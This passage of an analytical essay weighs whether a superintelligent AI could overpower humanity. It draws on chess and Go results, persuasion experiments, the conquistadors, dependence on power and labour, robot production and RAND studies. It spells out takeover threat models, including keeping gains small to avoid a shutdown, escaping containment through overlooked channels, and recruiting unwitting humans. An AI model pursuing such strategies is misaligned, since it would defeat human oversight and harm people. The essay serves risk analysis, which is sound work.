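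A danger can deserve precautions even when nobody can specify it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, ridicules the demand for a precise mathematical model before anyone may worry, since the people demanding one worry about many other things without it. It grants that ignoring speculative dangers is often wise. Fear of overpopulation, for example, led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and the predicted catastrophe never came. But ignoring speculative dangers also left countries unprepared for COVID when the virus was still confined to China.

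### Is there less left to discover than in 1026?

In 1026 the leading theory of motion was wrong about falling stones, and nobody knew what air was made of. Physicists now have equations that agree with practically every measurement of ordinary matter. Better theories may replace them, but any replacement has to give nearly the same answers for what people have already measured, just as Einstein's theory gives nearly the same answer as Newton's for a falling apple.

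The physicist Sean Carroll argues that this leaves no room for an undiscovered force in everyday life. If an unknown particle pushed on atoms strongly enough to matter, collisions between ordinary particles would have produced it, and accelerators would have found it. Unknown particles may well exist, but they must be too heavy or too short-lived, or interact too weakly with ordinary matter, to have much effect on everyday life. Chemistry has similarly firm limits. Lead has 82 protons in its nucleus and gold has 79, and chemical reactions don't change the nucleus, so no mind could find a chemical recipe for turning one into the other. *Strong uncontainability* cites the apparent absence of aliens as weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, since their absence would be harder to explain if such travel were possible.

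There is much more room for surprise in what known laws allow. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than most physicists had thought possible. Its electrons obeyed equations that were about sixty years old, but nobody had derived the result from them, and physicists were still arguing about the explanation decades later. For some systems, there can be no general method for deriving their behavior from the equations. The computer scientist Toby Cubitt told Quanta Magazine (2025) that even with "God's view" of such a system "you still can't predict what it's going to do". A superintelligence would face that limit too, and might have to discover seemingly miraculous materials in a laboratory, as Bednorz and Müller did.

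Known physics can also defeat a barrier that people thought was complete. *Rich domain*, another page in the same collection, mentions an evolutionary program used to design a timing circuit. The program tried random variations, kept the ones that scored best, and ended up with a radio that produced the right rhythm by picking up signals from a nearby computer. It found this solution without any knowledge of radio, which the engineers understood well but had not thought to guard against. An AI sealed inside a computer would be more likely to get out through an oversight of this kind than through a new law of nature.

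The human mind may hold more surprises than any machine or material, because scientists know so few of its rules. For example, nobody in 1026 could have guessed from looking at a face that still pictures shown at 24 a second would look like movement and could make people weep.

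## How far superior ability wins contests

An AI could astonish people and still fail to get its way against them. The fourth premise of the case for near-omnipotence is that the side that is much better at strategy, invention and persuasion wins. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but we have good records of contests between very unequal sides, including several in which the stronger side is a machine.

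### What a rating gap means in chess

If two chess players have Elo ratings of A and B, the first player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a 200-point lead gives a player an expected score of 76%, a 400-point lead gives 91%, and an 800-point lead gives about 99%.

Upsets do happen across a rating gap that large. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) presents a game in which a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko, whose rating was probably about 800 points higher. Esipenko missed several strong attacking chances before his own king came under attack. Young players often improve faster than their ratings, so the real gap in skill may have been smaller.

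Even a player with a 99% chance of winning each game would win a hundred in a row only 37% of the time. Similarly, an AI's plan to take over the world would probably fail if it had a hundred separate steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and a failure at any step ended the plan.

### How much skill makes up for a missing rook

Humans stopped being able to seriously challenge the best chess engines about twenty years ago. To make the games interesting again, developers trained versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, to play with some of their pieces missing from the start. The results show how much material it takes to offset a large gap in skill.

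*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast chess players. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers an event with prize money and long thinking times, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) covers an online challenge for titled players.

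| What the engine gave up | Opponent | Opponent's thinking time | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
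| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drew the match |

In Jerusalem, Leela moved at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to twelve games at once. Another engine scored the players' accuracy. Nobody with a score below 97% beat Leela at rook odds, and some people lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Leela kept the board complicated until its opponents made a serious mistake. It also avoided exchanging pieces, because each exchange makes the missing material count for more. Kaufman explains that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than by 5 to 4.

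More thinking time helps people a lot. At rook odds, Leela played at about a 2,900 level in blitz against top grandmasters, but only about 2,300 in the slow games in Jerusalem. With an hour per game and an extra knight, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led his eight-game match 4–3 before the last game, according to a post quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Leela Chess Zero estimates that a fair slow match would need an opponent rated about 2,400 at rook odds and 2,600 at knight odds. The best engines are rated around 3,600 at full strength, though almost entirely from games against other engines. On that rough scale, a missing rook cancels about 1,200 points of skill, which is more than the gap between a good club player and a grandmaster.

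Practice at playing from a weak position matters too. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, was far stronger than any human in ordinary chess but scored 7 points out of 21 against grandmasters at knight odds. After special training, Leela scored 15 out of 18 against Lenderman. By the Elo formula, those scores differ by about 400 points, although the opponents were different. An AI's performance in ordinary conditions may therefore be a poor guide to how well it could do from a weak position after practice.

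One participant in the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* remarked that such data is easy to twist to fit several worldviews. Someone worried about AI can point to grandmasters who lose with an extra rook, and someone less worried can answer that an extra queen makes the match fair. Both are right about chess, but nobody knows whether the handicap of being confined to a data centre would be, for a superintelligence, like missing a knight or like missing nearly all its pieces.

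### An amateur who beat a superhuman Go program

Elo ratings put all players on a single scale, on which a weak player should almost never be able to keep beating a champion. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found an exception in the board game Go. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which was far stronger than any human, by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

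The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play. KataGo was far better at Go than Pelrine, but it was not efficient relative to him in Yudkowsky's sense, because he could predict a mistake it would make repeatedly.

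KataGo's developers then added examples of the trap to its training, which largely stopped the original attack. In 2024, a group including Pelrine and Gleave tested that defence, along with repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers still won at least three-quarters of their games against each defence, mostly with variations on the ring. The programs were very strong on average but still had a weakness that was hard to remove, even though Go has simple rules and they could practise without limit.

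People facing a superintelligence could not count on finding a similar trick. The attackers needed a huge number of practice games against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. An AI's owners might have that advantage early on, because they could test a frozen copy as often as they liked. They would no longer have it if the AI escaped and could work out why it had been beaten.

### Out-arguing people without controlling them

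Persuasion differs from Go in that a person can lose an argument and keep their opinion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much better AI is than people at changing minds. They arranged nearly 19,000 text conversations, in most of which an AI or a human tried to persuade someone. In three of the four studies, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted about a non-political topic.

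The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from a tool that showed the debaters what the AI would have written in their place did not close the gap. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

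The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. In a fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by 21 pence.

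These are large differences between persuaders, but they don't amount to control over the listener. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The AI did better than every group of human persuaders but still failed to persuade about half of these people. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

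The listeners had also agreed to take part for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the AI has to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some users' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, after which some of them had one conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view.

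The researchers translated the results into votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, but eight weeks of covert argument moved it by only 1 point, which could have been chance. On a more sensitive scale of opinion, the covert effect was probably real but about a tenth as large as the open one.

Part of the reason is that 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. But people who saw more covert arguments were no more persuaded than those who saw fewer. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be much weaker than a sustained argument. The covert group was also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder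 would have risked losing users.

Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a superintelligence could surely do better. It could also choose its targets. Winning over one engineer who has the right password might be worth more than moving a million voters by a point. Still, the experiment showed that people have to be willing to have the conversation, a limit that better arguments alone don't remove.

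Mass persuasion can still do harm despite this result. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models already outperform standard campaign advertisements, and a one-point shift can decide a close election.

### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

People can decline to talk politics, but they can't stop attackers from targeting a computer that is on the internet. By mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited held steady at about 1.4%, but with the larger total, that meant about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of fewer than 700.

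Finding a flaw is only the first step for either side. An attacker has to turn it into a working attack on a system that people use, and most flaws are not worth the effort. Defenders have to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade people to install it. Superhuman skill at finding flaws did little to speed up software maintainers. When VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, it counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about.

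The arithmetic of the hundred chess games also applies to computer security, where it favors attackers. If defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each of a hundred dangerous flaws in time, they have only a 37% chance of fixing them all, and an attacker may need just one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Computer security is therefore one of the areas where superior ability looks most likely to win, at least against ordinary software. Programmers can prove that some small programs contain no flaws of a given kind, and an attacker would have to find another way into those. A break-in gives the attacker only what the computer controls, and the owners may be able to restore the computer from a backup.

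### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Small groups have sometimes gained control of millions of people. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo used the sixteenth-century Spanish and Portuguese conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean within about a decade, usually with no more than a couple of thousand men.

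Kokotajlo concluded that a takeover doesn't require overwhelming technology. In his view, the conquerors he studied combined a moderate technological lead with experience and diplomatic cunning, and exploited divisions among the people they invaded. An AI that was somewhat better than people in all these respects might do the same, long before it could build overwhelmingly superior technology.

Disease explains part of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor and a large share of the population. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed Atahualpa's father and set off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that Afonso had no such help. The people he fought had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, and many of them had guns. However, Afonso conquered ports that he could attack and supply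 by sea, and never controlled the great inland states of India.

Allies explain even more of the Spanish victory. In the final siege of the Aztec capital, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs. The Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the city in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, and he recovered because Tlaxcala took him in. The conquest was closer to a large rebellion in which the Spaniards ended up in charge than to 500 men defeating an empire.

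This makes the precedent more relevant to AI. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to want Spanish help, and they got the victory they wanted, but Spain then ruled them for three centuries. Rival governments or companies might similarly each welcome an AI's help against the others. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed Cortés in 1520, so he still depended on people he would later dominate.

The examples are all successes, which makes conquest look easier than it was. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four survived. Small expeditions with a technological lead sometimes made enormous gains and sometimes starved, and the outcome was hard to predict.

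### Weak states, emus and a cat

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 29% of them. Its share rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to more than half after 1950. He argued that strategy explains much of this pattern. When both sides fought the same way, for instance with regular armies in open battle, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When the weaker side chose the opposite approach, such as answering a conventional attack with guerrilla war, it won more often than it lost.

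These figures show that the side with more resources often fails to win. They are weaker evidence about superior ability, because the weaker side often won by choosing the better strategy, and a superintelligence would be good at choosing strategies. In many of these wars, the stronger side also had less at stake. The United States still had the weapons to fight in Vietnam when it left, but it no longer thought the war was worth continuing. An AI that didn't answer to voters might be less likely to give up.

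In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski (2016) made a similar point with animals. He argued that if Einstein wanted to put his cat in a carrier and the cat objected, Einstein would have to use force, and the cat might do well in the struggle. Ceglowski also cited the "Emu War" of 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to stop emus from eating farmers' wheat. The birds scattered, and the soldiers withdrew after firing about 10,000 rounds and claiming just under 1,000 kills.

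The emus won only at first. The government later paid hunters bounties for dead emus, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up fences. Cats sometimes escape the carrier, but people decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they can have kittens. Both stories are good evidence against costless omnipotence, since even a cat can injure its owner, but they give little reason to think that the less intelligent side keeps control of its future.

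### Chimpanzees and accumulated culture

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, like the one with chimpanzees, suggests that a modest difference in brains gave humans almost complete power over their nearest relatives. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that people are powerful because they copy skills from one another and improve them over many generations, so each person inherits far more knowledge than anyone could work out alone. Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845 shows how helpless clever people can be without the right culture. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families knew how to hunt seals, build snow houses and sew warm clothes.

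*Limits to Learning* applies Henrich's argument to AI and concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". Esther Herrmann and colleagues found some evidence for this in 2007, when they gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantities, and cause and effect, but the children were much better at learning by watching others.

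That conclusion still goes too far. The children were toddlers, and their reasoning had years left to develop. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra, so the ability to absorb a culture must depend on the brain. Sotala notes that Bostrom made this point about animals that stay well below human abilities even after intensive training. The essay itself says that evolution adapted human brains for imitation. A small change in the brain may have mattered enormously because it allowed knowledge to accumulate.

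Henrich's view weakens the simplest form of the analogy. A person alone in a forest without tools would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee, and humans needed hundreds of thousands of years to build up their present advantage. If power comes from accumulated knowledge, intelligence alone would not let a single machine dominate people. According to *Limits to Learning*, it would have to gather new knowledge by trial and error, and its early failures would be easy to notice. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself, but a machine could not practice taking over the world that way.

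But today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the culture that took people so long to build. Millions of copies could then share discoveries far faster than people can teach their children. In Henrich's terms, such a population would be a new culture rather than a lone genius, and its knowledge might grow much faster than ours. His theory is therefore a reason to doubt that an AI would dominate humans instantly, but not a reason to doubt that it eventually would.

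A more important difference is that chimpanzees had no part in making humans. They couldn't inspect our ancestors' plans, decide which tools to give them, or have one group of them monitor another. People can do these things while building an AI, but only as long as they notice what it is doing.

### When ability decides the result

Superior ability matters most when a contest consists of many small decisions. Suppose one side has a 51% chance of winning each exchange. It has only a 58% chance of winning most of 101 exchanges, but a 98% chance of winning most of 10,001. In chess, slightly better choices add up over many moves. A small advantage has much less chance to accumulate in a single conversation.

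Practice also matters. Sotala cites research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters develop real expertise because they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers generally don't develop it. An AI could practise breaking into software millions of times on its own computers, but it would have far fewer chances to learn how governments respond to an attempted coup.

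The starting position can matter even more than the size of the advantage. Imagine an AI that fights a long series of small contests, each for one unit of resources, against opponents who can never run out. If it wins each contest with probability p, and p is above one-half, then its chance of never losing everything is

1 − ((1 − p) ÷ p)^n,

where n is the number of units it starts with.

| Chance of winning each contest | Starting with 1 unit | With 5 units | With 20 units |
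|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 60% | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An AI with a small advantage would probably fail if it started with almost nothing, but would almost certainly succeed if it could first build up a modest reserve. The formula doesn't include its opponents' total wealth, so eight billion people with nearly all the world's resources would gain little from those resources if they risked them one unit at a time.

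The model assumes that the stakes stay small, but the weaker side benefits from raising them. An AI that starts with 20 units and wins 60% of contests would almost never lose everything in a long series of small contests, but it would lose a single contest for all 20 units 40% of the time. People who expect to be weaker should therefore force a decisive confrontation early, while they can still put everything the AI has at risk, for instance by cutting off its electricity. An AI that understood this would try to keep each gain too small to provoke such a confrontation.

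## Human leverage through physical dependence and force

People run the power stations and can cut off an AI's electricity, and an AI needs them for much else as well. For the AI systems of December 2026, this dependence clearly gives people leverage, contrary to the last premise of the case for near-omnipotence. If everybody stopped work tomorrow, power grids would fail and every AI would probably stop within weeks. A superintelligence built in the next few years would start with much the same needs. People's leverage over it would depend on how long those needs lasted and whether anyone acted in time.

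### What people supply

| What people supply | Effect of withholding it | Cost to people | What would end the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Stops the AI at that site once backup power runs out | Loss of everything else the site runs, or a blackout if the AI has spread widely | Power stations that robots run, fuel and repair |
| New chips | Slows growth but leaves existing chips running | Modest if only AI chips stop, severe if whole factories do | Chip factories that need no staff |
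| Repairs | Wears the AI down, slowly or suddenly depending on what breaks | The same decay in services that share the equipment | Robots that can find and replace faulty parts |
| Buildings | Limits future growth | Lost investment, jobs and useful computing | Robots that can build |
| Hands for everything else | Stops mining, transport and assembly | Stops the same work for everybody | Large numbers of general-purpose robots |

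Electricity gives people the quickest leverage, because computing is so concentrated. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a one-gigawatt data centre has the raw computing power of more than a million brains, and its owners could switch all of it off. The AI's program would still be on the disks, though, and any copy running elsewhere would carry on. Switching off one site would cause fairly little disruption, but switching off every site an AI might have reached would mean stopping computers that hospitals, banks and water companies use.

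Withholding chips works more slowly. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for spending and for computing power per dollar combine to a 3.75-fold increase each year. If the world's stock of AI computing grew at that rate, a one-year halt in deliveries would leave it at 27% of what it would otherwise have been, and a two-year halt at 7%. A few governments could probably arrange such a halt, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a halt would do little to an AI that already had enough chips for its purposes.

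A strike by the people who repair an AI's hardware might take years to work. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run for its language model Llama 3, which used 16,384 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. Software handled nearly all of these failures automatically. About 220 of them involved faulty chips or chip memory. Even if each of those faults had ruined a chip and nobody had replaced it, only about 9% of the chips would have failed per year, and it would have taken about seven years to lose half of them. A broken cooling pump or transformer could stop the whole site much sooner.

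### When AI could do without people

Self-sufficiency is the point at which AI systems could maintain and expand their own hardware and energy supply without human labour. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed testing for it by asking whether AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly dropped dead. They would have to keep the power stations running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips, build facilities to hold the chips, and find new materials when the old sources ran out.

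An AI could not pass this test through intelligence alone. It might know how to run a power station but still lose power if people had never installed robots to do the work. Cotra expects companies to install them quickly, since automation would make chips and electricity cheaper. She thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate for AI self-sufficiency is 50 years. Cotra and Lee discuss the reasons for this difference in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He has written about robots for years and has seen them spread slowly even when they worked. Six years ago he tried a delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but it still hasn't, although the company has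 grown a great deal.

Lee thinks robot bodies are a large part of the problem. Human hands have a dense array of touch sensors, and a cut finger heals by itself. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Cotra suspects that poor brains hold robots back more than poor bodies do, in which case better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings prevent which faults. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a good enough learner could recover the rest by trial and error. Lee's point is stronger for an AI that people suddenly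 abandoned than for one that had worked alongside them for years.

Full self-sufficiency may matter less than how many people an AI still needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. She can imagine that number falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the work. Lee doubts this because the jobs robots can't do are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile had even one such job, it would still need a person on site.

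The difference matters because a small workforce is easier to hire or coerce. Paying a thousand workers $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year, which a successful company could easily afford. Paying thirty million workers the same salary would cost $3 trillion a year, roughly the size of the French economy. An AI that needed 30 million people would have to leave most of the ordinary economy working, and many of those people might refuse to help if they learned what it was doing.

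Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three stages in the decline of this dependence. At "adequacy", machines could barely keep an industry going without people, and its output would collapse. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", the industry would produce more without any people in it. A strike by everyone who makes chips or electricity would eventually shut AI down if it came before adequacy, but for a while after that it would only reduce production. By the time AI production reaches supremacy, Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military, and thinks AI could then trivially take over the world if it wanted to.

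### How close robots are to replacing hands

Robots are becoming less dependent on fixed routines. Cotra points to videos from Google DeepMind in which general-purpose robots coped with slight changes in their surroundings. But a robot that usually succeeds may still need people nearby. For example, a robot that picks and packs parts with 96% success would fail about 40 times in a shift of 1,000 parts.

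Those failures are less serious if the robot can correct them. A robot with a 96% chance of success at each step would complete a 50-step job without a failure only 13% of the time. If it noticed each failure and could retry the step once with the same chance of success, it would finish the job 92% of the time. Some mistakes can't be corrected by retrying, such as dropping a wafer of finished chips.

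According to Lee, dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. He grants that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

He expects machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people handle the rest. The last few percent can take a long time to automate. He says that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

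Robots also have to be manufactured. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because it starts from few robots, most of them bought for research or publicity. The scarcest components are precision gears for the joints. The world's entire supply of these gears would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output.

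Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand soars at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making ten million a year would require factories with about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's largest, around 40,000 people to build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. To replace human labor with robots, an AI would therefore first need many people to build and run the factories.

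A robot that worked 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would put in as many hours as three and a half people on 40-hour weeks. About nine million such robots could match the 30 million workers in Cotra's guess, and at the upper end of the plausible range, factories could build that many robots in about a year. So production alone doesn't rule out self-sufficiency within ten years. But the robots would have to be as capable as people and last for years. If each one wore out after a year, factories would have to make nine million annually just to maintain the workforce.

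The estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion and leave out robots that build other robots. The expansion might therefore go faster under a superintelligence, which might also benefit from robots that people had bought for themselves. RAND, an American research institute, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. Every robot that takes over a human job could make an AI less dependent on people, if the AI could control it.

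### Could an AI wipe out humanity by force?

In 2025 RAND, which helped develop American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesized that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change, and set aside whether it would want to.

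They concluded that a nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors, even if every country fired all its weapons. They thought disease could plausibly cause extinction, though the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They also concluded that ordinary carbon emissions would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but that deliberately releasing industrial gases that trap more heat could.

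Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity might not cause extinction. It would leave about 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He judges that any of these attacks would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident.

According to the study, an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that aim, controlled the physical systems involved, could win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and could keep operating without human support. The last requirement is close to self-sufficiency, because the AI would have to eliminate the remaining humans after the society that maintained it had collapsed.

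These findings are good evidence that killing everyone is difficult, but much weaker evidence about how difficult it would be to control people. An AI that wanted to rule people could let them keep maintaining its power stations, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could keep secure control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work.

People can dominate those whose labour they depend on. Plantation owners in the French colony of Saint-Domingue depended almost entirely on the people they enslaved, yet they kept control for about a century because anyone who individually refused to work faced terrible punishment. The enslaved people ended slavery there only after a mass uprising in 1791. They had always had leverage as a group, but using it required coordination, and very many of them died in the process.

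### Fighting an AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what people could do after losing control of an AI that had copied itself around the world. It examines three options that the United States might in theory use quickly, alone and with global effect: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one.

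Using nuclear weapons to disable an AI might harm people more than the AI. Data centres' own buildings could partly protect them, while power grids would be badly exposed. People would lose electricity and communications, including anyone trying to organise a defence. Vermeer estimates that affecting the whole world would probably take more than a hundred weapons. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them and retaliate.

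Shutting down the internet would disrupt payments, traffic control, emergency services and the systems that run factories and utilities. In July 2024, a much smaller failure grounded thousands of flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Vermeer doubts that anybody could shut down the internet completely, because it has so many separate routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

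The specialised AI could compete with the rogue system for computing power, or find and delete it. This would do the least direct damage to people, but the specialised AI might disable computers they need or escape human control itself. Restrictions that kept it under control might also make it too weak to win. However, people could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to computers it could break into. Vermeer considers this option more promising than the other two, but highly speculative.

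He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. His study shows how little leverage people might have once an AI had spread everywhere and every available weapon would also harm them, whereas an AI that still ran in only three known buildings would be far easier to stop.

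### Borrowing human hands

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could get physical work done before it had robots by paying people, persuading them that the work was worthwhile, or deceiving them about its purpose. Paying people is easy to imagine, because millions of drivers and couriers already take instructions from an app. Persuasion seems less dependable, since even the AI that out-argued champion debaters failed to win over about half of the people who disagreed with it, but an AI could choose whom to approach.

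Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI could defeat humanity even without superintelligence. He imagined AI that could do anything a person working remotely could do. Because training an AI takes far more computing than running it, he estimated that the hardware used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. In his scenario, the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and grow to billions.

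Karnofsky asked readers to picture an equally large population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to overthrow our civilisation over the internet. He thought we should worry about them even though they had no bodies here. He thought our ability to unplug servers would make things harder for the AIs, but that they would probably find somewhere safe from shutdown. They could recruit human allies through threats, deception or honest promises of good treatment later. He expected some warning signs but noted that people in revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

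He explicitly assumes that AI systems around the world, including most of those people rely on for help, want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. Given that assumption, his conclusion is hard to dispute. The weakest step in his argument is from the AIs earning money to their being physically secure, because a rented building still depends on a local electricity supply and a government that tolerates what goes on inside.

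Hiring people also doesn't remove an AI's dependence on them. Workers can stop when the money runs out or when they discover what they are helping to build. But they may never find out, and they can't withhold their labour from an AI if they don't know they are working for it. Most of the tens of thousands of people who helped make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know its purpose until the government announced that the bomb had been dropped. A copper miner has even less reason to know where the copper ends up.

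### If the defenders advance too

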